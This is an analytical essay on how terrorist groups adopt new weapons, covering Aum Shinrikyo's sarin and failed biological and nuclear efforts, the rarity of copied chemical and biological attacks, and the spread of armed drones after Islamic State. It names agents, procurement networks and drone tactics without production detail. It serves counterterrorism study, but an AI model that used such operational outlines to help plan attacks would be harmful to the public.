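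The case for biological weapons was weaker. Japan's army had spread plague in China in 1940, and several governments had since studied anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons, but none had publicly shown that either could kill on the scale Asahara wanted. Warnings about bioterrorism may have helped persuade him that such weapons worked, even though no group had used them successfully. After his followers had failed repeatedly, he is said to have concluded that American officials exaggerated the threat to trick groups like his into wasting their efforts. Bleek takes this from Danzig's 2008 interview with Fumihiro Joyu, a former leader of the cult, so it is one man's memory of a remark made long before.

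Nuclear weapons were the best proven of all, having already been used on Japan. Asahara prophesied that the United States would attack Japan with them in 1996. He led a delegation to Moscow in 1992, and a senior follower, Kiyohide Hayakawa, made eight trips to Russia in 1994 alone. Hayakawa's notebook contained the words "Nuclear warhead. How much?" and a price of $15 million. A senator who took part in the American inquiry said it was unclear whether such notes recorded real negotiations. The cult also looked for uranium on a farm in Australia and found little. RAND concludes that Russian officials accepted the cult's money and attention but would not provide anything nuclear.

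Aum also pursued weapons that did not exist, so no other group had proved them. Its leaders talked about plasma guns that would atomise people, and about miles-wide mirrors that would float in space and reflect the sun's rays. Several members visited an archive in Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's papers on earthquake machines. Hideo Murai, who ran the cult's "Ministry of Science and Technology", was a former steel-company researcher and a science-fiction enthusiast, according to Laser Wars' *A Japanese Doomsday Cult’s Secret Search for Laser Weapons*.

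| Weapon | State proof | Peer proof | Could Aum obtain a working one? | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Strong | None | No | 0 |
| Nerve agents | Strong | None | Yes | 23 |
| Anthrax and botulinum toxin | Weak | None | No | 0 |
| Plasma guns, earthquake machines | None | None | No | 0 |

Which weapons Aum pursued depended little on how well others had proved them. The results depended much more on what the cult could obtain. States had clearly proved both nuclear weapons and nerve agents, but Aum killed people only with nerve agents, which it was able to make.

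Aum made its first attacks with botulinum toxin and returned to biological weapons in 1992 and again in 1993. A cult looking for proven weapons would have begun with nerve agents, so Aum's choice suggests a leader who had asked for the most potent poison. Non-state actors may still need at least a state's example, though. Aum discussed a plasma gun, which is very different from using one, and every agent it released in an attack had been part of some government's weapons research.

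Aum became more cautious after its attack in Matsumoto, which had shown it that sarin worked. RAND suggests that Asahara needed a dramatic event in 1995 because he had prophesied that Armageddon would begin then, and that the cult used sarin because its chemical programme was much further along than its nuclear one. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, in an interview with Lawrence Shainberg, called the subway attack an improvised response to news the cult had received. On both accounts, Aum was short of time and chose the weapon that had already worked for it.

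### The two helicopters

There is less solid evidence about Aum's remote-controlled helicopters than the number of citations suggests. Many histories call them the first terrorist drones, and Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues start their adoption curve with them. In *Death Cult Drones, Maybe*, Scheu and Bleek traced dozens of accounts and found that all the solid information came from one book, by David Kaplan and Andrew Marshall. About two thirds of the accounts cited other works that cited no solid source.

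According to that book, the cult paid a commercial supplier $36,000 for two helicopters in 1993 or 1994. The seller was worried and alerted the police, who did not follow up, but he still completed the sale. Members then crashed one helicopter into a tree and the other into the ground. Many writers say the cult intended to use the helicopters to deliver chemical weapons, but Scheu and Bleek found little support for this and consider it unclear how serious the idea was.

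The helicopters were already on sale and proven in civilian use, and Aum bought them without waiting for another group to use one as a weapon. The availability hypothesis predicts this, but the case is a poor test of it because the cult may never have tried to use them in an attack and apparently gave up after two crashes. Accounts of its biological programme are also weak evidence. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (Leitenberg, 1999) is subtitled "A case study in the serial propagation of misinformation".

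### Why failure did not stop it

Aum Shinrikyo kept returning to biological weapons despite repeated failures, when a group that needed to succeed should have given them up. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying of the biological programme at the study's launch, "It's striking that they kept coming back to this."

Aum Shinrikyo tried unproven weapons partly because Asahara heard little bad news about them. Several of his top lieutenants ran the weapons projects themselves and often exaggerated their progress to please him. The cult released its supposed botulinum toxin even after tests on mice had given no clear sign that it was poisonous and a member who fell into a vat of it had nearly drowned but shown no symptoms.

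The inner circle also had strong reasons not to object or leave. About a dozen people had personally carried out murders or attacks, so each of them risked prison if the cult broke up, and they had seen a member killed for wanting to leave. Because the work was secret, the biological programme also lacked the reviewers, rivals and visiting colleagues that a university laboratory has, any of whom could have pointed out that it was producing nothing useful.

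Aum also faced few consequences when its attacks failed. The police did not notice the attacks of 1990, and in 1993 they did not test the samples they collected. A group usually loses members or weapons when a bombing fails, but Aum lost only money, and it had plenty. Bleek thinks this emboldened the group. The arrests over the land purchase, though unrelated to weapons, did interrupt the programmes for more than a year. Danzig concluded from this that paranoia can disrupt such projects.

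These conditions help explain why Aum could act as a first adopter for so long. Asahara's fascination with apocalyptic weapons, a good example of what Dolnik calls expressive attachment, kept the programme going but did not help make the weapons work.

### Why so much money bought so little

Aum spent tens of millions of dollars on its weapons programme over several years, but Stratfor's *The Japanese Death Cult's String of Futility* (2018) judges the results to have been limited. A lack of tacit knowledge explains much of this. Seiichi Endo, who headed the biological programme, had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but he had little practice with bacteria, the source of both of the cult's biological agents. Danzig said that such work needs a "hands-on feel". He thought making chemical weapons was closer to following a recipe, at least for someone with the right training.

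Aum could use its money to buy buildings and equipment and to attract scientists who felt neglected elsewhere, but it could not quickly give Endo the experience he lacked. He would normally have gained it by working under a specialist for some years, which is awkward for someone who has to hide the purpose of the work.

Bad management may also explain Aum's failures. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the cult's nuclear and chemical programmes as engineering projects, blame fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological constraints and capricious leaders. Bleek writes that Aum's biological failures had as much to do with its bungling as with the difficulty of the task. If bungling was the main cause, a better-run group could succeed where Aum failed.

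Poor management can't fully explain why the biological programme failed, because the chemical programme had the same leader, wealth and atmosphere of flattery, yet only the chemical one killed anyone. The main chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had trained in organic chemistry, so his skills fitted his task, unlike Endo's. Biological weapons may be inherently harder to make, or Aum may have had the wrong biologist. Bleek leans towards the first explanation, because he thinks the cult would have met several further obstacles even if it had overcome the one that probably stopped it.

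People still draw opposite lessons from this record. The Strategist argued that with a little more time or luck the cult could have killed tens of thousands. Bergen (2026) cites the same case as a reason American officials should have been more sceptical, after 11 September 2001, that al-Qaeda could carry out a large attack with weapons of mass destruction. The biological programme supports Bergen's view, since it failed over three years with no sign of progress. The chemical programme went from failed assassinations to a mass attack in well under a year, which gives some support to The Strategist's argument, though 23 deaths are far fewer than tens of thousands.

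### Does one strange cult count?

If "others" means other non-state actors, Aum is a counterexample to the claim that such groups adopt advanced technologies only after others have proved them. It successfully used a nerve agent when no other such group had done so, and it had attacked with biological agents for years before that.

Aum also fits the availability hypothesis poorly. Sarin had existed for more than half a century before the cult first used it. If the weapon had just come within reach in the early 1990s, several groups should have tried to use it around then, but they didn't. By the START panel's estimates, Aum's biological attacks came about two decades too early. The cult's attempts followed internal changes, such as Asahara's prophecies and the lost election. Availability explains the timing of these attempts much less well than it explains which ones succeeded.

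Aum Shinrikyo was a doomsday cult and an unusual case among non-state groups. *Globally Aum* (Reader 2012) quotes Dolnik's verdict that it was "by far the most technologically innovative terrorist organization in history". Few groups have had as much money, and even fewer have wanted the world to end. Japan's strong legal protection of religious organisations also let Aum operate with little interference from the state. In the Bass model, one group's very high p is almost no evidence about the p of the rest. One early user among hundreds of groups is also rare enough to be consistent with the demonstration hypothesis.

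This reply is right about typical groups, but Aum may be less unusual than it looks. Its failures became known only because it later succeeded. If the cult had broken up in 1993, the botulinum attacks would probably have remained unknown, and the anthrax samples might still be untested. Other groups' failures may have stayed hidden in the same way.

Aum was also not alone in seeking a weapon that no other group had used. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) lists al-Qaeda's alleged attempts to buy nuclear weapons and material in the 1990s alongside Aum's. Al-Qaeda was a very different organisation, with political aims and a wide network of allies. Neither group obtained a nuclear weapon, but both tried before any other group had succeeded.

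Aum was an exception, so an analyst forecasting what most groups will do next year can largely ignore it. But groups like Aum matter when estimating the chance that somebody will be the first to use a new weapon, because a typical group will seldom go first. Danzig compared the danger from such cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty and one is loaded.

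## Why did so few groups copy chemical and biological attacks?

Aum Shinrikyo had no earlier example to follow when it attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attack gave other groups one. In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. Both attacks made news around the world. If one visible success is enough to prompt imitation, as it seems to have been for ransom hijackings, similar attacks should have followed within a few years.

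In *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, Leitenberg (2018) recalls that senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years, but it did not happen. By his estimate, about 22 years passed between Aum's production of sarin and Islamic State's production of sulphur mustard in 2015, the next time a non-state group made a chemical warfare agent. In *WMD Terrorism*, Ackerman and Jacome (2018) write that no non-state actor has unequivocally carried out an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, and they don't make an exception for Aum's sarin attack in Tokyo.

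### Plots, attempts and attacks

The best public counts come from START, the research consortium at the University of Maryland. Its POICN database covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots and attacks by non-state actors with an ideological motive. By 2016 it held 517 events, of which 400 involved chemicals and 107 biological agents. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes its successor, which holds 593 events from 1990 to June 2024.

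An "event" can be very minor. Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci (2014), in *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN*, explain that a group merely discussing whether to seek such a weapon counts as a plot. For the United States from 1990 to 2013, they counted 35 plots or failed attempts to acquire an agent, six cases in which somebody had an agent but did not use it, and 47 attacks. Binder's worldwide figures show a similar spread:

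| Events, 1990 to June 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| All events | 593 |
| Events that stopped short of an attack | 309 |
| Attacks and attempted attacks | 284 |
| Attacks that appear to have injured people | 159 |
| Attacks known to have killed people | 65 |

These 284 attacks killed at least 546 people in 35 years, or about two per attack. Only 28 were biological, and every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used a toxin, which cannot spread from person to person.

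START's *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database* lists attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots", but not hoaxes. Mailing an envelope of harmless powder is the easiest way to imitate the anthrax letters, so this kind of copying could have been common without affecting the database's counts.

Neither 1995 nor 2001 began a wave of real attacks. According to Binder, events of all kinds rose quickly in the early 1990s and have generally declined since about 2000. The total for 1998 is unusually high, but 22 of that year's events come from Chinese government reports about a single group. Binder also finds three large surges in attacks, each caused by one group: Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, between 2014 and 2017. A wave of imitation would have involved many groups at once, as the spread of suicide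 attacks did.

The number of plots that never became attacks followed a different course, rising fairly steadily from 1990 to 2005 and then dropping sharply. The Tokyo sarin attack and the anthrax letters may have contributed to this rise, but it began before either of them, and police were probably looking harder for such plots after 2001. At most, the two attacks led more people to consider these weapons.

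### What Tokyo proved

The Tokyo attack showed that a private group could secretly make a poison that armies had chosen for battle and use it to cause panic in a capital city.

Aum's attacks also showed how little the cult got for its effort. Despite its money and scientists, it killed 23 people with chemicals, less than a third as many as one man killed with a lorry in Nice. Zanders (1999) concluded in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that imitators would face "enormous obstacles" and that anything they made would probably be far inferior to a military agent.

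The Tokyo attack therefore gave groups that wanted headlines a reason to copy it, but gave little reason to those that wanted mass casualties. Al-Qaeda's leaders seem to have wanted mass casualties. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, reports that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, cancelled a planned attack on the New York subway for "something better". The centre found no evidence that the leadership considered crude poisons suitable for attacking the United States.

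The anthrax letters proved even less to most observers. Investigators attributed them to Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American biodefence laboratory. His success showed what a specialist with access to such a laboratory could do, which is little help to anyone else. But investigators did not name him publicly until 2008. For almost seven years, other groups could have believed that an ordinary terrorist cell had sent the letters, yet none managed anything similar. This suggests that a lack of ability held them back more than the lack of an example.

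### A warning that advertised the weapon

Al-Qaeda started its biological programme in 1999, after Aum had failed repeatedly with biological weapons but before the anthrax letters. Some of the evidence about its motives comes from two computers that a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought in Kabul in 2001. The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that a US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used one of the computers.

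The files included a message from Zawahiri to Atef, dated 15 April 1999. Zawahiri, who had been reading about chemical and biological weapons, wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by frequently worrying in public about how easy they were to make. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy.

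Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

Public alarm of this kind fits neither hypothesis well. Cohen's broadcast did not make a weapon easier to obtain, and no group had shown that a biological weapon could kill on that scale. But officials were in effect saying that such weapons were easy to obtain and could kill that many people, and Zawahiri believed them. He also said in his message that these weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones. Zanders criticised Western analysts for much the same mistake that year. He thought that grouping the three kinds of weapon together made chemical and biological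 weapons seem as devastating as nuclear bombs, while people still thought of them as cheap and easy to get.

George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, said instead that Aum's attack on Tokyo prompted al-Qaeda's interest. The two accounts are compatible, since the attack was one of the reasons for the alarm. Zawahiri's remark can't fully explain al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons. Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, and in the 1990s the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan, according to *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025). Al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction, and the warnings seem to have directed it towards a particular kind.

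If so, they directed it towards a programme that failed. Al-Qaeda's programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri dismissed his first scientist in 2000 because he was unhappy with the results. The replacement had a bachelor's degree and, in Leitenberg's judgement, was unqualified and achieved nothing. Harmouch, who runs a security consultancy, takes the programme much more seriously. She cites a former CIA officer who called it methodical and professional, and notes that the replacement told al-Qaeda's leaders his work had succeeded. His word is weak evidence, since Aum's lieutenants told Asahara similar things. But the American invasion of Afghanistan ended the work in late 2001, so we can't tell from its failure what a longer effort would have produced.

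Officials can hardly raise money for vaccines and detectors without explaining the danger, and attackers can hear the explanation too. The memo is good evidence that this happened once, but much weaker evidence that warnings cause attacks. Between 1998 and 2005, American agencies ran exercises with scenarios that Leitenberg calls "very highly exaggerated to hysterical", and no wave of biological attacks followed.

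### Chlorine in Iraq

The closest case to copying was in Iraq, where the weapon was much simpler. Between October 2006 and June 2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out about 20 vehicle bombings that also released chlorine, an industrial chemical that armies had used as a weapon in the First World War. One attack exposed as many as 300 civilians to the gas, but the campaign ended soon afterwards (Markus Binder, Jillian Quigley and Herbert Tinsley, *Islamic State Chemical Weapons*, Combating Terrorism Center).

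The chlorine bombings may have stopped for several reasons. Columb Strack, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts*, writes that the chlorine made the bombs no deadlier than explosives alone. It did attract the attention of American forces, who hunted the people responsible and arrested a man they considered a key leader. The Iraqi government also seems to have suspended chlorine shipments. The record can't show which of these mattered most.

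No other group copied the chlorine bombings at the time, although chlorine is common and the bombings were widely reported. The Tamil Tigers' use of chlorine in 1990 had not started a trend either.

### Islamic State's chemical attacks

Strack found no further reports of Sunni jihadists using chemicals until June 2013, when Iraqi forces arrested five members of the same organisation who reportedly planned to make chemical agents. By then the government in neighbouring Syria had been using chemical weapons for several months. The organisation, renamed Islamic State, began its own chlorine attacks in August 2014 and used sulphur mustard the following year.

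Binder, Quigley and Tinsley think that Syria's use of these weapons, and Iraq's under Saddam Hussein, probably helped to draw Islamic State's attention to them. In that case, states had proved the weapons first, and one of those states, Syria, was an enemy that Islamic State was fighting. But the timing of the group's attacks fits the availability of materials and facilities at least as well. Islamic State captured Mosul in June 2014, which gave it laboratories, industrial chemicals and somewhere to work undisturbed. Its chemical attacks began about two months later and stopped when it lost the city in 2017. The five arrests are the best evidence for Syria's influence because they came a year before the capture of Mosul, but one small cell is limited evidence.

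Estimates of the number of attacks vary widely. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley count possibly 37, while Strack counts at least 76 but warns that many are unverified. Leitenberg suspects that the higher figure is inflated, because both Islamic State and the Syrian government had reasons to exaggerate. In 2023, UN investigators had evidence of at least 13 attacks and unconfirmed reports of 35 more (UN News, *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban, found reasonable grounds to believe that Islamic State used sulphur mustard in an attack on the Syrian town of Marea on 1 September 2015 (OPCW, 2024).

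Casualties were low by any count. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley could confirm one death and 39 probable injuries from the mustard attacks, which are the best documented.

Islamic State did not boast about its chemical attacks and did little to turn them into a demonstration for other groups. The same three researchers surveyed more than 80 issues of its magazines and weekly newspaper. They found no mention of chemical weapons in any issue published within a week of 16 chemical incidents, though the group regularly celebrated very small victories. Its leaders may have been disappointed with the weapons or may have feared outrage among their supporters.

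Islamic State also made little use of the weapons abroad. Researchers examined 77 international attacks and plots from May 2014 to January 2017, and none involved a chemical device. Interest grew later. Binder counts 36 abandoned or intercepted plots between 2015 and 2020, and says that their rise and fall trailed the group's own attacks by one to two years. Imitation could explain the lag, but Binder attributes it to the general growth of the group's foreign operations.

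### Why the number stayed small

Difficulty explains the absence of biological and nerve-agent attacks fairly well. Al-Qaeda and Aum both failed with biological weapons, and Islamic State, which controlled a city, apparently never made a nerve agent. But difficulty cannot explain why attacks with simpler poisons are also rare. START's records include 12 people who each killed at least five others with chemical, biological or radiological agents, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Many terrorists could presumably do the same, yet few have tried.

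For simple chemicals, the better explanation is that terrorists have easier ways to get the same result. Plotters are known to have abandoned 32 plots, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. In 2017 a cell in Sydney, directed by Islamic State, gave up a planned chemical attack, tried and failed to bomb an airliner, then returned to the chemical plan before the police stopped it. On the battlefield, according to Strack, Islamic State found that small drones frightened enemy troops about as well as chemicals did and cost less. A group can learn from a successful chemical attack that the method works, but it will copy the attack only if it prefers chemicals to the bombs and guns it already has.

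Fear of losing supporters is harder to test, because groups seldom explain why they decided against a weapon. *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) studied 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012. Groups that had attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which the researchers interpret as a general willingness to break taboos. This suggests that the taboo restrains other groups, though only eight groups in the data had attacked such sites. Groups with more allies were also more likely to pursue or use these weapons, which matches earlier research in START's *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key*. Allies can pass on skills and materials as well as enthusiasm. As with suicide attacks, personal contact may have mattered more than hearing about a famous success.

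Harmouch mainly credits intelligence agencies and armed forces. In her view, al-Qaeda had the ambition and even the technical ability to attack the United States with chemical and biological weapons, but failed because governments broke up its laboratories and killed or captured its specialists. Policing did stop some plots, and the loss of Mosul ended Islamic State's production. But government action is a less convincing explanation for why so few groups tried at all.

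Harmouch warns that the pressure has eased since American forces left Afghanistan in 2021, while al-Qaeda's leaders still write in favour of these weapons. If pressure was the main restraint, attacks should now increase, but they had not by June 2024, when START's data end. The last year with more than ten events of any kind was 2017, and every attack recorded since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia. Three years may be too short a test, and START's database, which is built from public sources, would not include a group still preparing in secret.

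## How did Islamic State come to use drones, and who copied it?

Islamic State advertised its armed drones, though it said little about its chemical weapons. In January 2017 it released a video showing nearly a dozen examples of consumer drones dropping small munitions on its enemies. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler 2018) collects estimates that the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 such attacks a month in Iraq and Syria that spring. Hundreds of armed groups have since used drones in attacks. This looks like imitation of Islamic State's well-known success, but drones could have spread without that example, because consumer models were also getting cheaper and easier to fly throughout this period.

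### Flights before the quadcopter

Non-state actors had been flying drones for a decade before Islamic State did. Hezbollah first encountered drones in 1992, when an Israeli one guided the airstrike that killed its leader. In 2004 Hezbollah flew an Iranian-designed drone over northern Israel and released a video of the flight. It launched at least three more in its 2006 war with Israel, one of them reportedly loaded with explosives, and Israel shot them all down. Hamas also had Iranian help. Palestinian security forces broke up one of its drone plots in 2013, and the next year Hamas flew at least two drones into Israel. It published pictures of one that seemed to carry missiles, though the missiles may have been dummies.

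Attackers without a state behind them achieved even less. Aum Shinrikyo crashed its helicopters, and in 2011 the American authorities stopped a man who planned to attack federal buildings with remote-controlled model aircraft. *The Exploration of Terrorist's Use of Unmanned Aerial System* (Genest, 2019) excludes state-sponsored groups because a sponsor provides money, training and better machines. That seems right for testing what ordinary groups can do, but Hezbollah's flights still count as proof from a peer if other groups were watching them.

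By 2013, several non-state actors had armed a drone or planned to, but there was no well-documented case of one of their drones killing anyone. The demonstration hypothesis predicts almost no attempts before the first success. There were few attempts, but they came from unconnected groups over about 20 years. This pattern is closer to the early, clumsy stage of the adoption curve that Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues describe.

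### From filming to bombing

Ready-to-fly quadcopters with cameras went on sale to consumers in about 2013. By August 2014 Islamic State had published drone footage of a Syrian air base that it captured the same month. It used drones for scouting, for propaganda and for directing other attacks before it used them as weapons. The first known deaths from its drone weapons came in October 2016, when a drone carrying a hidden bomb killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it.

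For armed consumer drones, the five dates are:

- *Available:* about 2013.
- *First tried by a non-state actor:* by December 2015, when Kurdish forces say Islamic State made a similar attempt against them.
- *First successful:* October 2016.
- *Taken up by a second group:* by 2017, when groups linked to al-Qaeda were also arming consumer drones. Some of them may have started independently.
- *In common use:* by 2023, when 91 non-state groups carried out at least one drone attack.

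The first success came about three years after the product did, compared with more than half a century for sarin.

The attacks killed few people. Military officials believed that Islamic State's drone bombs had killed more than a dozen in all, although a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital was receiving at least ten people a day with injuries from them. The drones had a larger effect on the fighting, and showed that a group without an air force could harass an army that had one. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, recalled a day in early 2017 when Islamic State flew 70 drones and the Iraqi offensive "nearly came to a screeching halt". His side controlled the sky with conventional aircraft but could only fire small arms at the drones.

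The drone campaign was also short. Reported sightings had fallen to seven in September 2017. By then, American aircraft had bombed the group's drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and the group was losing the territory it worked from.

### How a consumer product became a programme

Some of the best evidence on how the group managed this comes from 21 internal documents about its drone programme, which Iraqi forces recovered in Mosul. The researcher Vera Mironova passed them to the Combating Terrorism Center, which published them with an analysis in January 2017. They include a four-page form on which a drone crew recorded checks before and after a flight, the type of mission and comments on how it had gone. Two completed forms came from different Iraqi provinces, so the group was trying to run its drones by the same rules in different places.

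Fighters filled in the forms during 2015, and the types of mission they could tick included "bombing" and "explosive plane". Islamic State was therefore planning to use drones as weapons at least nine months before its first known success, and well before it had a peer's success to copy. Rassler concludes that the sudden campaign of 2017 probably followed a year or more of preparation.

Islamic State bought drone parts and other equipment through front companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain, run by two brothers from Bangladesh. Between October 2014 and August 2015, these companies bought from at least nine firms in the United States and Canada. The early purchases were apparently meant for a project to counter the American drones that were watching and attacking the group, so it was planning its response to state drones before it had armed any of its own.

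An American strike killed one of the brothers in December 2015, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several associates within days, but the bombing campaign still peaked more than a year later. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that tracks weapons, traced nine captured drones to seven retailers, none of which had supplied the brothers. Rassler counts at least 16 suppliers in seven countries in all. Consumer drones have many sellers, and closing one network evidently did not cut off the group's supply.

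Captured accounts show that the group spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. The Pentagon responded with a $700 million programme to find defences. Plenty of armed groups could afford thousands of dollars a month, but few controlled cities, which Rassler considers the critical advantage. Territory gave Islamic State factories, captured explosives and room to practise. Its bureaucracy already made rockets and mortars to common standards, and the drone programme worked in much the same way.

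### What had Islamic State already seen?

States had already proved that armed drones worked. The United States and Israel had been killing militants with them for years, and Islamic State's own members were among the targets. But those were large military aircraft that the group couldn't obtain. Hobbyists had proved the cheap alternative, with videos showing that a quadcopter was easy to fly and took good pictures. Hezbollah, another non-state group, had shown that drone footage made good propaganda.

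None of this showed that a cheap quadcopter was worth using as a weapon. The attempts by Hezbollah and Hamas involved different aircraft and had mostly failed. Islamic State combined an idea that states had proved with a product that civilians had proved, and found out for itself whether the combination was useful in battle. In that respect it was a first adopter, or one of a few if the al-Qaeda groups started independently.

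Islamic State took much less of a risk than Aum because its drones were useful for filming and scouting from the start, while Aum's biological programme was useless unless the weapon worked. Islamic State could buy drones, train pilots and lose a few machines while it experimented, and it would still have had its footage if the bombing had failed.

Genest applies the sociologist Everett Rogers's 1962 theory of how innovations spread. Rogers thought people adopt an innovation faster if it has a clear advantage, suits what they already do, is simple, can be tried first and produces results that others can see. The last two features partly substitute for each other, because a group that can cheaply test something itself has less need of anyone else's proof. This suggests that groups will wait for a demonstration mainly when their own trials would be expensive or dangerous, which quadcopter trials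 are not.

### Who followed, and how quickly?

Rassler wrote in 2018 that photographs and videos of Islamic State's drones were all over the internet and would help others to copy them. Genest predicted in 2019 that many more terrorist groups would soon adopt drones. The number of groups using drones did rise. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* reports that six non-state groups carried out at least one drone attack in 2018 and 91 did in 2023. In *What's driving conflict today*, ACLED, which records political violence, counts 469 such groups over five years, including militias and gangs. Of these, 58 used drones in an attack for the first time in 2025.

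The imitators with the closest ties to Islamic State were slow to use armed drones. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), its affiliate around Lake Chad, joined in 2015. In 2022 it released a video of military camps that it said it had filmed by drone, according to ADF's *ISWAP Use of Weaponized Drones Alter the Battlefield in Lake Chad Basin* (2025). The following year, the Institute for Security Studies' *ISWAP's use of tech could prolong Lake Chad Basin violence* warned that the group was already running trials with explosives. Its first known armed drone attack came on 24 December 2024, when four drones took part in an assault on a Nigerian army base and injured at least five soldiers. Two more soon followed, in Damaturu and Abadam (Institute for Security Studies, *Lake Chad Basin insurgents raise the stakes with weaponised drones*).

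Islamic State's affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, followed a similar course. According to Lawfare, it used drones to guide a ground assault in Mali in August 2022 and began using armed ones in May 2025, in an attack that killed 64 soldiers. The Somali branch used armed drones in January 2025.

| Group | First known use for filming or scouting | First known armed attack | Gap |
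|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | August 2014 | October 2016 | about 2 years |
| ISWAP | 2022 | December 2024 | 2 to 3 years |
| Islamic State in the Sahel | August 2022 | May 2025 | almost 3 years |

Each date is the latest the event could have happened, and three groups are a small sample. Still, the two affiliates took at least as long to go from filming with drones to bombing with them as Islamic State, which had to work out the method itself. If doubt about whether the method worked had been the main obstacle, the affiliates should have been faster, because Islamic State had shown in 2017 that it did.

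ISWAP's case suggests other obstacles, including the need for training and a supply of drones. Former fighters told the Institute for Security Studies that trainers from Islamic State had improved the group's military skills, and Daily Maverick's *Lake Chad Basin's remote, vulnerable military bases in terror group's crosshairs* (2025) puts the number of trainers at six or more. ADF's *ISWAP Turns to Armed Drones* (2026) cites a Nigerian newspaper report that ISWAP fighters had acquired 35 drones via Lake Chad. Solano's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026) recounts that armed drones played a key part in four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian forces in late October 2025.

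A study that the Institute for Security Studies released in November 2026 traces ISWAP's progress from equipment looted from a technical college in 2013 to purpose-built workshops on islands in Lake Chad, with money and technical guidance from the wider Islamic State network (allAfrica's *Iswap Uses Drones, Satellite Technology to Sustain Operations* (2026)). The study describes this as one of the most significant cases of an African armed group adopting technology, particularly because no foreign state sponsored it (ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026)). It contrasts ISWAP with JAS, a rival faction that grew out of the same Boko Haram insurgency but has a much looser structure. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory would predict that the better-organised faction gets further with a technology that needs specialists and workshops.

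A group didn't need to belong to the Islamic State network to adopt drones. Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa* cites ACLED's count of at least 69 drone strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali since 2023 by JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel and a rival of Islamic State there. Two Islamic State affiliates had carried out about 20 between them, mostly in Nigeria. JNIM started at least a year before they did, even though they had direct links to the organisation that had made the method famous. The two affiliates may have learned as much from watching JNIM as from Islamic State itself.

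In Syria, Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that had once belonged to al-Qaeda, began with consumer drones much like Islamic State's. It later formed specialist units and began making its own drones, and it used armed drones extensively in the offensive that overthrew the Syrian government in late 2024. Hamas, which had worked with Iranian-style aircraft for years, used cheap commercial drones in its attack on Israel in October 2023. Both groups had probably seen Islamic State's videos, and both used drones in similar ways. Hamas took about seven years to follow Islamic State, even though it had a state sponsor that could offer better drones.

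Mexican cartels were flying drones before Islamic State was. *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, dates the cartels' first documented use, for smuggling, to the early 2010s. It says that they integrated drones into their wider operations over the past four years and now routinely attack rivals and police with them. Solace Global's *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025) mentions a dedicated unit of drone operators and attacks in the states of Michoacán and Jalisco. The cartels therefore had drones and pilots years before they routinely used armed drones. They may have copied Islamic State, but by the time they armed drones in large numbers, the war in Ukraine offered a much bigger example.

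### Ukraine as a new source of proof

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to the most intensive use of drones in any war so far. By March 2024 the Ukrainian army was acquiring at least 50,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones a month, for a few hundred dollars each. Pilots steer these drones by watching live video from them. Some early techniques on both sides resembled Islamic State's, so states may have learned from a terrorist group before other non-state actors learned from the states.

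The war in Ukraine differs from Islamic State's campaign as a demonstration of what drones can do. It has lasted for years, and thousands of videos of it circulate online. It also shows states using drones that an armed group could afford, whereas states usually prove a technology with equipment that only a government can buy, as the United States did with its drone strikes.

From about 2018 to 2024, most groups with consumer drones mostly repeated what Islamic State had done. The Houthis in Yemen, who got long-range drones with Iran's help, were an exception. This pattern has begun to change. HTS used FPV drones in its 2024 offensive, and Dass has traced their spread to terrorist groups in the Sahel.

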